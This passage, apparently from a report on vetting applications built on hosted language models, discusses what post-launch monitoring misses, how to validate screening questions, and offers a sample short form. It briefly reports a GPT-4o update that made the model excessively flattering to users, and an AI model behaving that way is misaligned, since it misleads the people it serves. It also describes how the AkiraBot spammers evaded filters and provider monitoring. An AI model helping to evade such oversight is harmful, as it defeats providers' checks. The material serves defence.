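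Public validation is hard to find for any of these schemes, so an organisation that copies one is relying on its designers' judgement about which answers matter.

### What monitoring misses

Some facts appear only after launch, such as who has got past an age limit or what users ask for. *Best practices for deploying language models* (2022), by the AI companies OpenAI, Cohere and AI21 Labs, lists approval of applications as one possible measure alongside rate limits, content filters and monitoring for unusual activity. OpenAI dropped its own approval process five months later.

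Monitoring can miss a large spam operation. SentinelLABS's *AkiraBot* describes a program that used OpenAI's API to advertise a dubious search-ranking service through the contact forms and chat boxes of small businesses' websites. The program copied text from each site and had the model write a message tailored to it. Because every message was different, spam filters had no repeated wording to block. By January 2025, the program had successfully spammed more than 80,000 sites.

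OODA Loop's *OpenAI helps spammers plaster 80,000 sites with messages that bypassed filters* reports that the spamming went unnoticed for four months. It may have lasted longer, because SentinelLABS found versions of the spammers' program dating from September 2024 up to the time of its report. OpenAI disabled the spammers' API key after SentinelLABS shared its findings.

The program instructed the model to act as a helpful assistant that generates marketing messages, so a single request would have looked much like one from an honest business. A form might not have exposed it either, since "personalised marketing messages" would have been a true description. Comparing the form with actual usage could have worked better. The program reached 80,000 sites in four months, or about 20,000 a month. If the operators had declared 500 messages a month, the provider could have detected the excess automatically.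 If they had declared 20,000, a reviewer could have asked whether the recipients had agreed to be contacted.

Automated monitors also miss many problems that don't involve deception. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) found that people, rather than monitors, detected 38.3% of incidents in Microsoft's generative AI services, compared with 13.7% in its other services. The generative AI services also had a higher false alarm rate, at 11.0% against 3.8%. Most of their incidents involved poor performance or failed deployments. A gradual change in how a chatbot treats a lonely user is probably harder for software to detect than a service that has stopped working.

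Another difficulty is that cloud providers, partner companies and developers who build on a model may each see only part of an incident, as Sidhu and colleagues point out. They also found no widely adopted system for recording near misses, although more mature high-risk industries have such systems. Some diffuse harms come to light only if the people affected report them, so a provider needs a complaints channel that is open to people who don't use the product.

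Harm can also begin with a change that the application's developer didn't make. In April 2025, an update made GPT-4o excessively flattering, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. The company later wrote that its standard tests and a trial with a small number of users had looked good, although some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. Asking the developers of custom chatbots to fill in a form again would have achieved little. As the provider, OpenAI knew about the update and was in the best position to repeat the relevant tests.

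### Checking the form against what happened

After a year, the provider can count how many harmful applications each question flagged. It has to look equally hard for harm among flagged and unflagged applications, or the questions will seem better than they are. Suppose the outsiders question flagged 30 of 50 harmful applications, and the provider detects 90% of those 30 but only 30% of the other 20. It will record 27 flagged cases and 6 unflagged ones, and conclude that the question flagged 82% of harmful applications when it really flagged 60%. The provider should also count serious problems that reviewers fixed before launch.

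The provider should repeat this check even if a question works well at first, because the question may become less predictive over time. The third version of EPSS slowly became less accurate over two years, and its developers replaced it. They released a fifth version in June 2026, and Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports a score of 0.633 for it, compared with 0.514 for the fourth version on the same data. These figures come from the developers, but EPSS scores are public, so outsiders such as Martinuz and Ceravolo can run their own tests. A provider could allow similar tests by giving researchers anonymised answers and outcomes.

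### A sample short form

The form below has eight questions, each tied to a decision. "Evidenced" means researchers have linked the answer to later harm or a related outcome, even if only in another field. "Judged" means the reason for asking is how the harm would happen or how bad it could be.

| Question | Decision it changes | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Can users make realistic images, video or voices of real people? | If yes, require blocks on sexual and deceptive uses before launch | Judged |
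| In one session, can the product read private data, read content from strangers and send anything out? List every permitted destination. | If it can do all three, remove one or have a person approve what goes out | Judged |
| Does it make or influence decisions about anyone's health, money, work, care or liberty? | If yes, carry out a full review | Judged |
| Do you expect users under 18, or people looking for emotional support? | If yes, require tests of long conversations and a route to human help | Judged |
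| Which version did you test on realistic cases, and what went wrong? | If none, or if the answer is blank, require a test before launch | Evidenced (recalls of medical devices) |
| What serious incidents, recalls or bans have your products had in the past four years? | If any, review this application first | Evidenced (workplace injuries and device recalls) |
| If a person checks the output, what share of planted errors do they catch? | If unknown, don't count the check as a safeguard | Judged |
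| How many outputs do you expect each month? | Sets the level of use at which monitoring alerts staff | Judged |

Every developer would answer the first four questions, mostly with a yes or no, and give the expected number of outputs. Only developers who answer yes to a relevant question would need to describe their tests and human checks. The provider should look up past bans in its own records, because a developer it has banned has reason to leave that answer blank.

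Before using the form, the provider could try it on a few hundred past applications. If the first four questions flagged 80% of them, the form would barely help reviewers choose which ones to examine, and the provider would need to narrow the wording. It could also set a date for removing any judged question that hasn't changed a decision by then, except questions about catastrophes, which may be worth asking even if they don't change a decision for years.
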